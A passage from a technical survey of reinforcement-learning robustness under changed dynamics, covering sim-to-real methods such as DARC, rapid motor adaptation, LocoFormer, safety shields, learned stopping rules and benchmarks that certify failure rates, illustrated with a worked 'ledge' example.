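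In a second experiment, Dann and colleagues gave both methods the same number of steps in the "real" environment, itself a simulation, and then trained new policies entirely in the learned simulators. Policies trained in their method's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in simulators fitted by maximum likelihood to data from a reward-seeking policy failed on three. This is better evidence that the method produces useful simulators, although it does not separate the effect of the data collection from that of the fitting.

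### Changing the reward instead of the dynamics

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) corrects the reward instead of the simulator. Its method, DARC, penalizes transitions that are more likely in the simulator than in deployment.

The derivation starts from the episodes $\tau$ that a developer would like to see, which have high reward and are likely under the deployment dynamics $P'$:

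$$p(\tau) \propto P_0(s_0) \prod_t P'(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, e^{r(s_t, a_t)}.$$

A policy running in the simulator produces episodes with probability

$$q(\tau) = P_0(s_0) \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The best policy makes $q$ as close to $p$ as possible. Minimizing the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ cancels the starting-state term and is equivalent to maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[ \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) + \log \frac{P'_t}{P_t} \Big],$$

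where $P'_t$ and $P_t$ are the probabilities that the deployment environment and the simulator give to the transition at step $t$. The first two terms are the maximum-entropy objective, and the third is the correction.

DARC estimates the correction with two classifiers, without modelling either environment. The first predicts whether a state, action and next state came from the simulator or the deployment environment. The second makes the same prediction from the state and action alone. The correction is the first classifier's log-odds for deployment minus the second's. The second classifier is necessary because a transition might look simulated only because the policy visits that state more often in the simulator.

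On the ledge, with a dry simulator and wet deployment, each safe step has a correction of $\log(0.9/0.99) = -0.095$ and each fall has one of $\log(0.1/0.01) = 2.303$. The average is −0.071 per step. Over the whole path, this lowers the value of the ledge from 0.951 to 0.601, so the long path correctly looks better. If every reward were ten times larger, the corrected value of the ledge would be 9.16, compared with 8 for the long path, although the true value of the wet ledge would be 5.90. The correction would be too small because it depends on how unlikely the transitions are and not on how much reward they lose.

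DARC works best when deployment makes some transitions impossible or nearly impossible, because it penalizes those transitions heavily. Eysenbach and colleagues disabled a joint on each of three simulated robots, and in a fourth task they added an obstacle behind a running robot. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded a policy trained directly in the changed environment. Ordinary fine-tuning in the changed environment did as well as DARC on two tasks.

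The method can fail in several ways:

- **The simulator is too pessimistic.** The average correction for any action is never positive, because it is minus a KL divergence. If the simulated ledge is wet and the real one is dry, the correction lowers the ledge's value from 0.590 to about 0, although it is really worth 0.951. The theoretical guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the best deployment policy earns about the same in both environments.
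- **Deployment lacks a transition that the task needs.** If every route in the simulator goes through a gate that is locked in reality, the penalty keeps the policy away from the gate but does not provide another route.
- **The simulator lacks a transition that the solution needs.** A policy cannot practise opening the gate with a key that exists only in the real world. The guarantee requires every possible deployment transition to be possible in the simulator too.
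- **The simulator has too little randomness.** A deterministic simulator gives almost every real outcome a probability of zero, so the ratio breaks down. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adding noise or combining several simulators.

### How much data, and from where

The methods need very different amounts of deployment data, partly because they have different amounts to learn.

| Method and test | Deployment data |
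|---|---|
| System identification, two pendulum parameters | 50 runs |
| Offline domain randomization, four masses | 20 or 40 runs |
| ASAP, four ankle joints of the real humanoid | 100 motion clips |
| ASAP, all 23 joints | More than 400 clips |
| DARC, simulated robots | One step for every ten in the simulator |
| Policy-aware simulator learning, four simple tasks | 1 million steps |

The figure for all 23 joints is why Gao and colleagues corrected only the ankles on the real robot. Agile movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The ankles also have a mechanical linkage that is hard to simulate. Beyond a certain point, more data might not have helped much. In a simulated test, increasing the number of samples from 4,300 to 43,000 reduced the final tracking error by only 0.65%.

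DARC used 5 to 10 times less deployment experience than training directly in the deployment environment. Collecting a million steps of deployment data is harder to justify, since standard algorithms can usually learn tasks as simple as balancing a pole within that many steps. A simulator that takes so much data to build saves real experience only if developers reuse it for other tasks.

Where the data come from can matter more than how much there is. A policy that always takes the long path produces no information about the ledge, so a simulator fitted to its log can have any slip probability. Fickinger and colleagues prove that when the log covers only some states and actions, the fit converges to the set of distributions that explain those states and actions equally well, and the data can't be used to tell which one is true. Dann and colleagues' bounds contain a factor for how much more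 often a policy visits a state and action than they appear in the data. This factor is infinite for any state and action missing from the data.

Collecting new data with each new policy helps correct a simulator that makes the ledge look too safe, because the policy goes there, falls, and produces data that show the mistake. It doesn't help when the simulator makes the ledge look too dangerous, because the policy stays away. A policy that seeks out simulator errors would find both kinds, but on a real ledge it would have to risk falling.

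## Adapting or stopping during deployment

Engineers can use deployment data to correct a simulator and train a new policy. A policy can also use this data while it runs, because its recent states and actions contain evidence about the dynamics. If a robot commands its knee to bend by ten degrees and it bends by only seven, the motor may be weak or the load heavy. A policy that takes this history as input can adapt within an episode, without further training. If the history suggests that training did not cover the present situation, the robot can stop, or hand control to a person or a simpler program.

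### What knowledge of the dynamics is worth

Suppose again that the slip probability $p$ on the ledge is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1. The long path earns 0.800 and the short path averages 0.781. A policy that is given $p$ before it chooses a path takes the ledge whenever $p$ is below 0.044 and averages 0.842. Knowing $p$ therefore adds 0.042 per episode compared with always taking the long path.

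A walker usually has to estimate $p$. Suppose a corridor with the same floor leads to the two paths, and slips in the corridor do no harm. After 20 steps there, the best rule is to take the ledge only if the walker has not slipped. This rule averages 0.820, which achieves about half of the possible gain.

Without the corridor, memory does not help. A safe step on the ledge makes continuing more attractive, and a slip ends the episode, so evidence that $p$ is high always comes too late to use. Practising on the ledge would be worse, because 20 steps there end in a fall 58% of the time. Chen and colleagues' theorem about randomization and memory does not cover such cases.

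### Rapid motor adaptation

Legged robots are well suited to adaptation because each step they take provides evidence about their dynamics. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, to adapt in a fraction of a second. They note that collecting even three to five minutes of data on new terrain may be impractical, since a robot that cannot yet walk there will fall and damage itself. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, therefore does all its training in simulation, in two stages.

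In the first stage, the policy receives information that only a simulator can supply. A list $e$ of 17 numbers gives the payload and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the terrain underfoot. An encoder network $\mu$ compresses $e$ to eight numbers, $z = \mu(e)$, and the policy chooses each action from $z$, the current state and the previous action. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so $z$ comes to encode the facts about the environment that help the policy choose actions.

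A real robot has no access to $e$, so the second stage trains another network to estimate $z$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator can calculate the true $z$, so this is ordinary supervised learning. Kumar and colleagues collect the training data by letting the simulated robot walk with the network's own estimates, which are poor at first. If the robot walked with the true $z$ instead, the data would contain only good walking, and the network would never be trained on the stumbles that follow from a bad estimate.

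During deployment, all the networks stay fixed. The estimate changes ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

Estimating eight numbers is easier than recovering all 17. Two physical changes may affect the robot's movement in the same way, in which case no history can tell them apart. That does no harm if they also call for the same response. In simulated tests, estimating the physical parameters themselves worked worse than ignoring them:

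| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Given the true $z$ | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization, with no estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimates of the physical parameters | 56.5% |
| $z$ tuned on 40,000 samples from the test environment | 41.7% |

Rapid motor adaptation closed 80% of the performance gap between a policy given no information about the dynamics and one given the dynamics parameters. The test favoured fast methods because the parameters changed about once a second, too often for slow tuning to keep up. The test conditions also went only slightly beyond those used in training. For example, the heaviest payload was 7 kg in testing and 6 kg in training.

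The real robot carried 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. With plastic over its feet, it also crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one of these runs, parts of the estimated $z$ changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed while the robot regained its normal rhythm, as an estimate of slipperiness should.

### Teachers, students and longer memories

A similar scheme had already worked on the larger robot ANYmal. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) first trained a "teacher" policy that received the shape of the ground around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions and its internal summary of the terrain, using only a history of readings from the robot's joint and body sensors. A student trained directly by reinforcement learning,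 without a teacher, could not climb a slope or a step. The teacher apparently makes learning easier by separating the problem of walking on known ground from that of working out what the ground is like.

Varying the student's memory from 20 milliseconds to 2 seconds made little difference on smooth slopes but a large one on steps, especially when the hind legs reached a step that the front legs had already hit. Under a steady sideways push, the student with the longest memory strayed 35.5% less than the one with the shortest. The robot could still climb steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load that the simulator had never included. In a robotics competition, it completed four one-hour missions without a fall.

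ANYmal had no camera in these tests, and Lee and colleagues note that it would walk off a cliff if an operator told it to. The robot could sense the ground only by touching it with its feet. That is enough for a step or a patch of mud, but it would not detect a cliff edge until it began to fall.

More recent work uses transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, which can draw on a long history directly. He and Xu trace the approach to a 2024 project by Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues, in which a transformer trained in randomized simulation walked the humanoid robot Digit outdoors. The policy adapts "in context", meaning that its input changes while its weights stay fixed.

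*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) extended the memory to as much as 18 seconds and trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. The memory also carries over from one attempt to the next. Training maximizes the total reward over several attempts, so a fall can increase that total if it improves later attempts.

LocoFormer was tested in simulation on ten robots that were not in its training set and scored by how far it moved towards a goal, with 1 as the maximum. It averaged 0.96 initially and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. On TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, practice raised the score from 0.87 to 0.96. A transformer with a memory of only 64 steps averaged 0.78, even though it received a description of each robot's body. An older type of recurrent network, trained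 in the same way as LocoFormer, scored only 0.37, so memory helps little unless the network can learn to use it.

In demonstrations on real robots, the same policy learned to walk on three legs two or three seconds after Liu and colleagues locked one knee. When they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for at least seven seconds before learning to move forward with large swings of its thighs. A four-legged robot balancing on its hind legs fell on the first attempt and walked stably on the third. Liu and colleagues do not give success rates for these demonstrations, so they show only that such recoveries are possible. Training this policy took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot.

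### Resemblance to the training conditions

Kumar and colleagues say their method requires training to cover the situations the robot will meet. Yet their robot walked on sand and a foam mattress, and LocoFormer coped with missing legs, none of which appeared in training. Success seems to depend on whether a new change affects movement in the same way as one seen in training.

In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to give similar codes to histories from the same simulated dynamics and dissimilar codes to histories from different dynamics, without trying to reproduce any physical parameter. In one test, they varied a robot's mass in training but kept its joint damping fixed. The encoder's codes for unfamiliar damping levels still fell in order, presumably because mass and damping both resist motion. The method can fail if the changes in training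 had much weaker effects than the change in deployment, because the codes are then too close together to represent it.

Their hardest test disabled one motor after 200 steps. The table gives the reward earned after that point:

| Body | Domain randomization | Rapid motor adaptation | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 182 | 394 | 596 |
| Walker2d | 739 | 292 | 952 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,593 | 2,862 | 2,071 |
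| Ant | 1,533 | 72 | 1,003 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that their encoder represents a dead motor much like a joint with extreme damping, which gives the policy a familiar input. That may explain the results on Hopper and Walker2d. But on Ant, plain domain randomization beat both adaptive methods, and rapid motor adaptation did much worse than randomization even when nothing had changed (1,033 against 3,909). A policy that relies on an estimate of the dynamics may do worse than one without it when the estimate is wrong.

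### Safer adaptation and adaptation by calculation

A policy may take dangerous actions before its estimate is good. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, add a filter that checks each action first. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance,

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t),$$

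and finds the weights $b_i$ that best fit the transitions observed so far. The weights serve as a description of the current dynamics. They go to the policy as an input, and to the filter, or "shield", which predicts the result of several candidate actions and blocks those that come too close to danger.

The minimum safe distance depends on how wrong the predictions have been. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets this margin from past errors. With 99 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same distribution as the past errors, it exceeds the margin at most 5% of the time. An adaptive version adjusts the margin when the errors change over time.

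Kwon and colleagues report that their method balances reward and safety better than earlier methods on a set of simulated safety tasks, including some with hidden parameters outside the training range, with only a modest slowdown. The method suits hazards that a robot approaches gradually, such as an obstacle, but is poorly suited to the ledge. If four or fewer of the 99 past steps were slips, the 95th smallest error comes from a safe step, so the margin doesn't account for falling. At $p = 0.04$, five steps on the ledge end in a fall 18% of the time.

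When a developer knows exactly how the dynamics have changed, a calculation can replace the estimate. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, consider a learner whose opponent starts to behave differently, which changes the transition probabilities the learner faces. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the learner's policy and $\kappa$ a number that describes the opponent. At a local optimum, small changes to $\theta$ do not affect the expected return to first order. A change of $\Delta\kappa$ disturbs this balance, and the following correction approximately restores it:

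$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta_{\text{old}} - H^{-1} M\, \Delta\kappa.$$

$H$ contains the second derivatives of the expected return with respect to $\theta$, and $M$ describes how the gradient with respect to $\theta$ changes with $\kappa$. Both depend on effects that spread through all later steps of the episode, so the method reduces computation by tracking them for only a limited number of steps. In a pursuit-evasion game, the corrected policy earned more reward against the changed opponent than the original policy, and it was a better starting point for further training.

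The correction is local and requires the return to vary smoothly near a well-defined optimum. On the ledge, the best choice switches suddenly, so a developer could not tell from small changes around $p = 0.01$ that the long path is better at $p = 0.1$.

### States that the data never covered

Sometimes a policy has no basis for choosing an action, however much it adapts. Suppose a policy learns by copying an expert, and the changed dynamics carry it to a fork that no demonstration reached. One possible expert turns left there and another turns right, but both would have produced the same demonstrations. Whichever way the learner turns, it is wrong for one of them. More demonstrations from the training environment do not help, because none of them reach the fork. The learner can guarantee good behaviour for every possible expert only if it can stop.

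It then needs a way to recognize the fork. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three warning signs in video streaming, where a learned policy called Pensieve chooses the picture quality from the recent speed of the network. Pensieve beats a simple rule based on how much video the player has stored when the network resembles its training data, and usually loses to it otherwise. Rotman and colleagues therefore wanted to switch to the simple rule when one of these signs appeared:

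- The recent network speeds look unlike those in the training data.
- Five policies, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, disagree about what to do.
- Five value functions, also trained from different starting weights, disagree about how much reward to expect.

For the two kinds of disagreement, Rotman and colleagues dropped the two most extreme of the five outputs and switched only after several warnings in a row, so that one odd reading would not trigger the change. If the threshold is too low, the system abandons a good policy during ordinary fluctuations, and if it is too high, the system keeps a bad one. To compare the signs fairly, they set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on familiar networks. In preliminary tests on unfamiliar networks, switching limited the damage, but how well it worked depended heavily on which sign was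 used.

Disagreement among policies is an appealing warning sign because it depends on the policies' decisions, so a strange state does not trigger a warning if every policy handles it the same way. However, policies that differ only in their starting weights may all make the same mistake without triggering a warning.

### Validators chosen to disagree

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, choose the dissenting policies deliberately and prove how well the result works. Their learner receives the expert's states and actions from the training environment, but only the states the same expert visits in the test environment, which may have any dynamics and any starting states. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows where good drivers went but not how they moved the steering wheel.

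For an expert whose actions involve no randomness, the algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

1. From a finite list of candidate policies, keep those that match every action in the training demonstrations. Choose any one of them as the base policy.
2. Use the expert's runs in the test environment to select a small group of the remaining candidates as "validators".
3. Run the base policy, and stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

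The expert is one of the candidates that survive the first step, but the learner cannot identify it. If the validators always disagreed with the base policy at least as early as every surviving candidate would, the base policy would stop before it could depart from the expert. Using all the survivors as validators would achieve this, but some of them would disagree with the base policy almost anywhere, even in ordinary training conditions, so the policy would hardly ever finish an episode.

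A group of at most $1/\rho$ validators (rounded up) is enough to limit late stops to a fraction $\rho$ of the recorded test runs, on average, regardless of the number of states or the length of the episode. Suppose someone draws $K$ validators and one challenger at random from the same pool. By symmetry, the challenger objects before every validator with probability at most $1/(K+1)$. A standard result from game theory then gives a way to draw validators so that this bound holds for every challenger, including the unknown expert.

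The guarantees cover two quantities. One is the stopping rate in the training environment, where stops are needless. The other is the regret in the test environment, which here means the extra cost that the policy incurs before it stops, compared with the expert over the same stretch. With $n$ runs of each kind, $|\Pi|$ candidates and probability at least $1-\delta$, the stopping rate and the regret, as a fraction of the largest possible cost of an episode, are both at most

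$$6\sqrt{\frac{6\,k \log|\Pi|}{n}}, \qquad k = \lceil \log_2(5/\delta) \rceil.$$

No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The formula still requires about 2.1 million runs of each kind for a million candidates, 95% confidence and a limit of 10%.

If the expert's actions are partly random, a single disagreement means little, so the algorithm adds up the differences between each validator's action probabilities and the base policy's. It stops when the total for any validator exceeds a limit. The guaranteed bound shrinks more slowly in this case, in proportion to the inverse fourth root of the number of labelled runs.

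SeqRejectron responds to unfamiliar states but not to changed probabilities among familiar ones, so it may not stop on the wet ledge. If the demonstrations show an expert crossing the dry ledge, they cover every step of it, so all the surviving candidates agree there and the policy never stops. Its regret by Goel and colleagues' definition is zero because the expert would fall just as often, but its deployment regret is 0.210.

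### How well stopping works in practice

Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version with only 30 demonstrations per task, letting the expert take over when the policy stopped. They chose the stopping budget from training episodes alone, aiming for handovers in at most 5% of them. The table shows how far these handovers closed the gap in return between the unaided policy and the expert after the change.

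| Task | Change | Gap recovered | Handovers in training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Mass raised by 40% | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Selecting validators carefully helped less than the theory might suggest. It clearly beat a random group of the same size only on the pendulum, where it left 0.2% of the gap instead of 27%. On the other four tasks, a random group did about as well, and so did a simple rule that stops when enough policies in the pool disagree with the base policy.

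How the pool was trained made more difference. On BipedalWalker, copies of the base policy trained on resampled demonstrations recovered 16% of the gap. Policies trained to match the demonstrations while disagreeing with the base policy on the test states recovered 51%. This supports the worry about ordinary ensembles, whose training does not push members to differ on those states. The most useful ingredient is therefore data on the test states, which a developer is least likely to have because there may be no expert runs to record in a new environment before the first deployment.

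Some changes were hard for the validators to detect. When BipedalWalker's torque was cut to 60% of normal or wind was added, stopping recovered only 11% to 14% of the gap. Stopping recovered none of the gap after a single shove at the start of the episode, because the later states looked like those in training.

The guarantees also don't account for any harm from stopping. They limit how often the policy stops in training but not in deployment, where a large change could make it stop in nearly every episode. The experiments assume that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty. Even so, in one version of Space Invaders, a late handover did worse than leaving the original policy in control. Switching is easy in video streaming, since a player can change to the simple rule between any two segments. A car can often pull over, but a walking robot that stops partway along a wet ledge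 still has to get off it.

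## How robustness is measured, and how the methods compare

Goel and colleagues measured how much of a lost return their method recovered, Kumar and colleagues counted successful runs, and Rajeswaran and colleagues reported a 10th percentile. Each team also chose its own changes to test. Their results are good evidence that the methods can work, but can't reliably be used to rank them. A fair comparison needs a common test. Which method ranks first on that test can depend on which parameters its designers change and by how much, whether they let training cover the same values, and how they score the results.

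### Inside and outside the training range

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a common test for changed dynamics at a time when they could find none. It has six simulated control tasks, each in three versions. The fixed version keeps every physical parameter at its default. The random version draws new values for each episode from a range around the default, and the extreme version draws them from bands just outside that range. For a one-legged hopper, the values are:

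| Parameter | Fixed | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60, or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

Training on each of the three versions and testing on each gives nine combinations. The interpolation score is the success rate when training and testing both use the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates, two from training on the fixed version and testing on the random and extreme versions, and one from training on the random version and testing on the extreme version. A single low rate reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. For example, success rates of 90%, 60% and 10% have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 38%.

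Packer and colleagues picked the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random one and fail in the extreme one. The size of the drop therefore depends on how they built the test and can't be used to estimate the loss from a real change. Comparisons between methods are more informative. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks, in percent. RL² trains a network with memory to adapt from one episode to the next, while the methods in the other rows use a simple network without memory.

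| Method | Fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms generalize better than methods designed to improve generalization. The table supports this only in part, since EPOpt with PPO has the best interpolation score. But EPOpt improved on PPO in only three of the six tasks, all three with continuous actions, and it mostly failed to learn anything when combined with A2C.

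RL² scored low mainly because it was hard to train. It often failed even when nothing changed, and so did plain PPO when it used a network with memory (26.5% on the fixed version). Policies with memory, such as LocoFormer, have since done much better with far more training. The lasting result is that training on varied dynamics, with no special mechanism, produces policies that cope fairly well with similar variation.

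Results also differed greatly between tasks. On the hopper, PPO's success rate was 85.5% in the fixed version, 39.7% for interpolation and 10.4% for extrapolation. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, A2C scored 100% for interpolation and 93.6% for extrapolation. A test of easy tasks, or one that stays within the training range, may show no difference between methods. Kim and Sreenath's RAPO, for example, did about as well as ordinary PPO inside its training range and clearly better only outside it.

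### Averages and worst cases

Suppose someone tests two policies at slip probabilities of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. The policy that takes the long path always earns 0.8. The policy that takes the ledge has a higher average, 0.820, but a lower worst-case score, 0.696. Adding a fifth test at 0.1 would reduce the ledge policy's average to 0.774, so it would score lower on both measures.

A worst-case score depends on a single condition, and adding conditions can lower it but never raise it. Noise also tends to push the score below the true minimum, because it is the lowest of many noisy averages. A low percentile is a compromise between the worst case and the mean. In the EPOpt experiments, it showed an improvement in the bad cases that the mean would have hidden.

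The choice matters in practice too. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark of mostly visual changes. The results included tests in a driving simulator, where the weather, lighting and road layout stayed the same throughout each episode. Changes to these conditions are therefore changes in the starting state under the researchers' taxonomy. The table shows the returns of four methods for learning from images. The training figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published graphs.

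| Method | Training | Easy weather | Medium weather | Hard weather | New roads | Average of the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 92 | 90 | 63 | 45 | 13 | 53 |
| SVEA | 90 | 98 | 65 | 22 | 3 | 47 |
| PIE-G | 90 | 57 | 58 | 22 | 12 | 37 |
| DrQ | 38 | 32 | 22 | 23 | 16 | 23 |

SRM has the highest average return, while DrQ has the highest worst-case return. In its worst condition, DrQ also keeps 42% of its training return, while the other methods keep less than 15% of theirs. But DrQ's training return was much lower, and SRM's return is about twice DrQ's or more in three of the four tests. Papers should therefore always report the return alongside any percentage loss.

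Return has another weakness when the dynamics change. A heavier robot uses more energy, and many reward functions penalize energy use, so its return can fall even if it walks just as far. Packer and colleagues avoided this problem by counting successes, such as walking 20 metres. Success rates discard information, though, since a car that has to reach a hilltop in 110 steps fails if it takes 111, just as it would if it never got there.

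### A worse policy or a harder environment

On any measure, a policy's score can fall because the policy copes badly with the change or because the environment has become harder for every policy. Comparing the policy with a matched policy, one trained in the test environment, separates the two causes. On the wet ledge, the matched policy takes the long path, so the original policy could have avoided 0.210 of its 0.361 loss.

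Packer and colleagues' nine combinations include a rough version of this comparison. The score of a policy trained and tested on the extreme version shows what training can achieve there, and it can be compared with the score of a policy trained on the fixed version and tested on the extreme one. But the three summary scores leave out policies trained on the extreme version, so a low extrapolation score could mean either that policies transfer badly or that the extreme version is hard even for policies trained on it. The second explanation is plausible for some settings, since a very light, long pole is difficult to balance.

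A policy trained on the whole extreme version is also an imperfect match for any one setting within it, because it may have to compromise between weak and strong motors. Training a separate policy for each setting avoids this compromise, but those policies can also train badly, as happened with HalfCheetah in Reda and colleagues' work.

### Scoring recovery after a change

Most robustness tests freeze the policy. Wibowo and colleagues also wanted to measure how well an agent recovers if it keeps learning. They trained three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) in their small grid for 250 episodes, introduced one of the five changes described in the first section, and trained for another 150 episodes.

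Their shift adaptation score uses success rates between 0 and 1. Let $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ be the average success rates before and after the change, $Z_{\min}$ the lowest rate after it, and $Z_{\text{end}}$ the rate at the end. Let $T$ be the time the agent takes to reach a target of 0.90 after its low point, and $H$ the length of the whole period after the change. If the agent needs no recovery, $T$ is 0, and if it never reaches the target, $T$ equals $H$. The score is

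$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\, Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \frac{T}{H}\big(1 - (Z_{\text{end}} - Z_{\min})\big)\big(1 - Z_{\text{end}}\big)}, \qquad Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1 - Z_{\text{post}}}{2 - Z_{\text{post}}}\big(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}}\big).$$

The numerator rewards good performance after the change, especially at the end. The denominator lowers the score for a slow recovery, unless the agent finishes with a perfect success rate. Averaged over five runs, the scores were:

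| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Observations | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Rewards | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |

No algorithm did best under every change. DQN had by far the best score when the dynamics changed, but the worst when the starting state changed. Several of the smaller differences could be due to chance, because results varied a lot between runs.

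The formula can give a higher score to an agent that lost more performance. If two agents both average 0.6 after a change, but one averaged 1.0 before it and the other 0.6, the first gets a $Z_{\text{final}}$ of 0.714 and the second gets 0.6. This helps DQN, which had an average success rate of 0.958 before the change, compared with 0.813 for A2C and 0.73 for PPO. The main result does not depend on this advantage, however. DQN had the highest plain average after the dynamics changed, at 0.804, compared with 0.585 for A2C and 0.458 for PPO. A2C had the highest after the starting state changed, at 0.724, compared with 0.593 for PPO and 0.553 for DQN.

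These results measure relearning and give little information about how a frozen policy would do. Wibowo and colleagues separately report the immediate effect of each change, as the difference in success rate between the last episode before the change and the first one after it. But each success rate is an average over the previous 50 episodes, so one new episode can move it by at most 0.02.

### Certifying a failure rate

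A company that buys a policy may be able to run it but not inspect it. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose an acceptance test for this situation. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. Combining the two prevents a policy from passing as safe by giving up early. The test then has four steps:

1. Choose a change to the environment and the highest acceptable failure rate, such as 5%.
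2. Run $N$ independent episodes under that change and count the failures, $k$.
3. Find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with so few failures.
4. Certify the policy for that change if this upper bound is no more than 5%.

For the third step, GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{N-j} = \delta.$$

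The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer if the true rate is $p$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the true failure rate is below the bound with 90% confidence. If there are no failures, the equation becomes $(1-p)^N = \delta$, and 45 episodes are enough to certify a bound of 5%. Testing many settings gives a bad policy many chances to pass by luck, so GS and colleagues divide $\delta$ by the number of settings.

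In one test, a simulated car had to drive to a goal while avoiding hazards. Its controller was trained with a version of TRPO that penalizes unsafe behaviour. GS and colleagues drew new physical parameters for each episode, with a randomization level of 0.25. The controller failed in 431 of 10,000 episodes, a rate of 4.31% with an upper bound of 4.82%, so it passed.

The same controller did not pass when nothing changed. It failed in 459 episodes, which gave an upper bound of 5.12% on its failure rate. The difference of 28 failures is about what chance alone would produce. Not passing therefore means only that the evidence is too weak to rule out a true rate above 5%. Without the correction for testing 12 settings, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed. At a randomization level of 0.50, it failed in 5.25% of episodes, with an upper bound of 5.81%.

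The certificate covers an average over the random parameters, so a controller that always failed on the slipperiest 4% of floors and never failed elsewhere could still pass. It also applies only to the distributions of dynamics and starting states in the simulator, which someone has to match to the real ones.

A lower failure rate doesn't always mean that a policy is more robust. A controller trained with ordinary PPO failed in 19.5% of episodes under normal conditions and 12.4% when its commands reached the car five steps late. It completed the task in every episode, so all the failures were safety violations. The delay apparently made the safety limit easier to meet.

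GS and colleagues also calculate a guaranteed minimum for the average return, but it is too loose to be useful. The car's average return with no change was about 23, and the guaranteed minimum was −277. Their formula gives a looser minimum when the range of possible returns is wider, and their figures imply a range of 20,000. Failure rates avoid this problem because they lie between 0 and 1.

### A common test for 23 algorithms

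*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. (This is a different team from the Chen and Hu who analysed domain randomization.) The library contains 17 robust algorithms, two of them also designed to satisfy safety limits, and six standard ones for comparison. The team tested them under 273 settings with changed conditions.

Two earlier benchmarks had a similar aim. RRLS (Zouitine et al., 2024) focuses on continuous control with uncertain dynamics, while Robust-Gymnasium (Gu et al., 2025) covers more tasks and more kinds of change. The table follows Chen and colleagues' own comparison, so its categories suit their library.

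| | RRLS | Robust-Gymnasium | RobustRLlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust algorithms evaluated | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Kinds of change, out of observations, actions, dynamics and rewards | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Delays | No | No | Yes |
| Changed appearance or goals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several changes at once | Partly | Yes | Yes |

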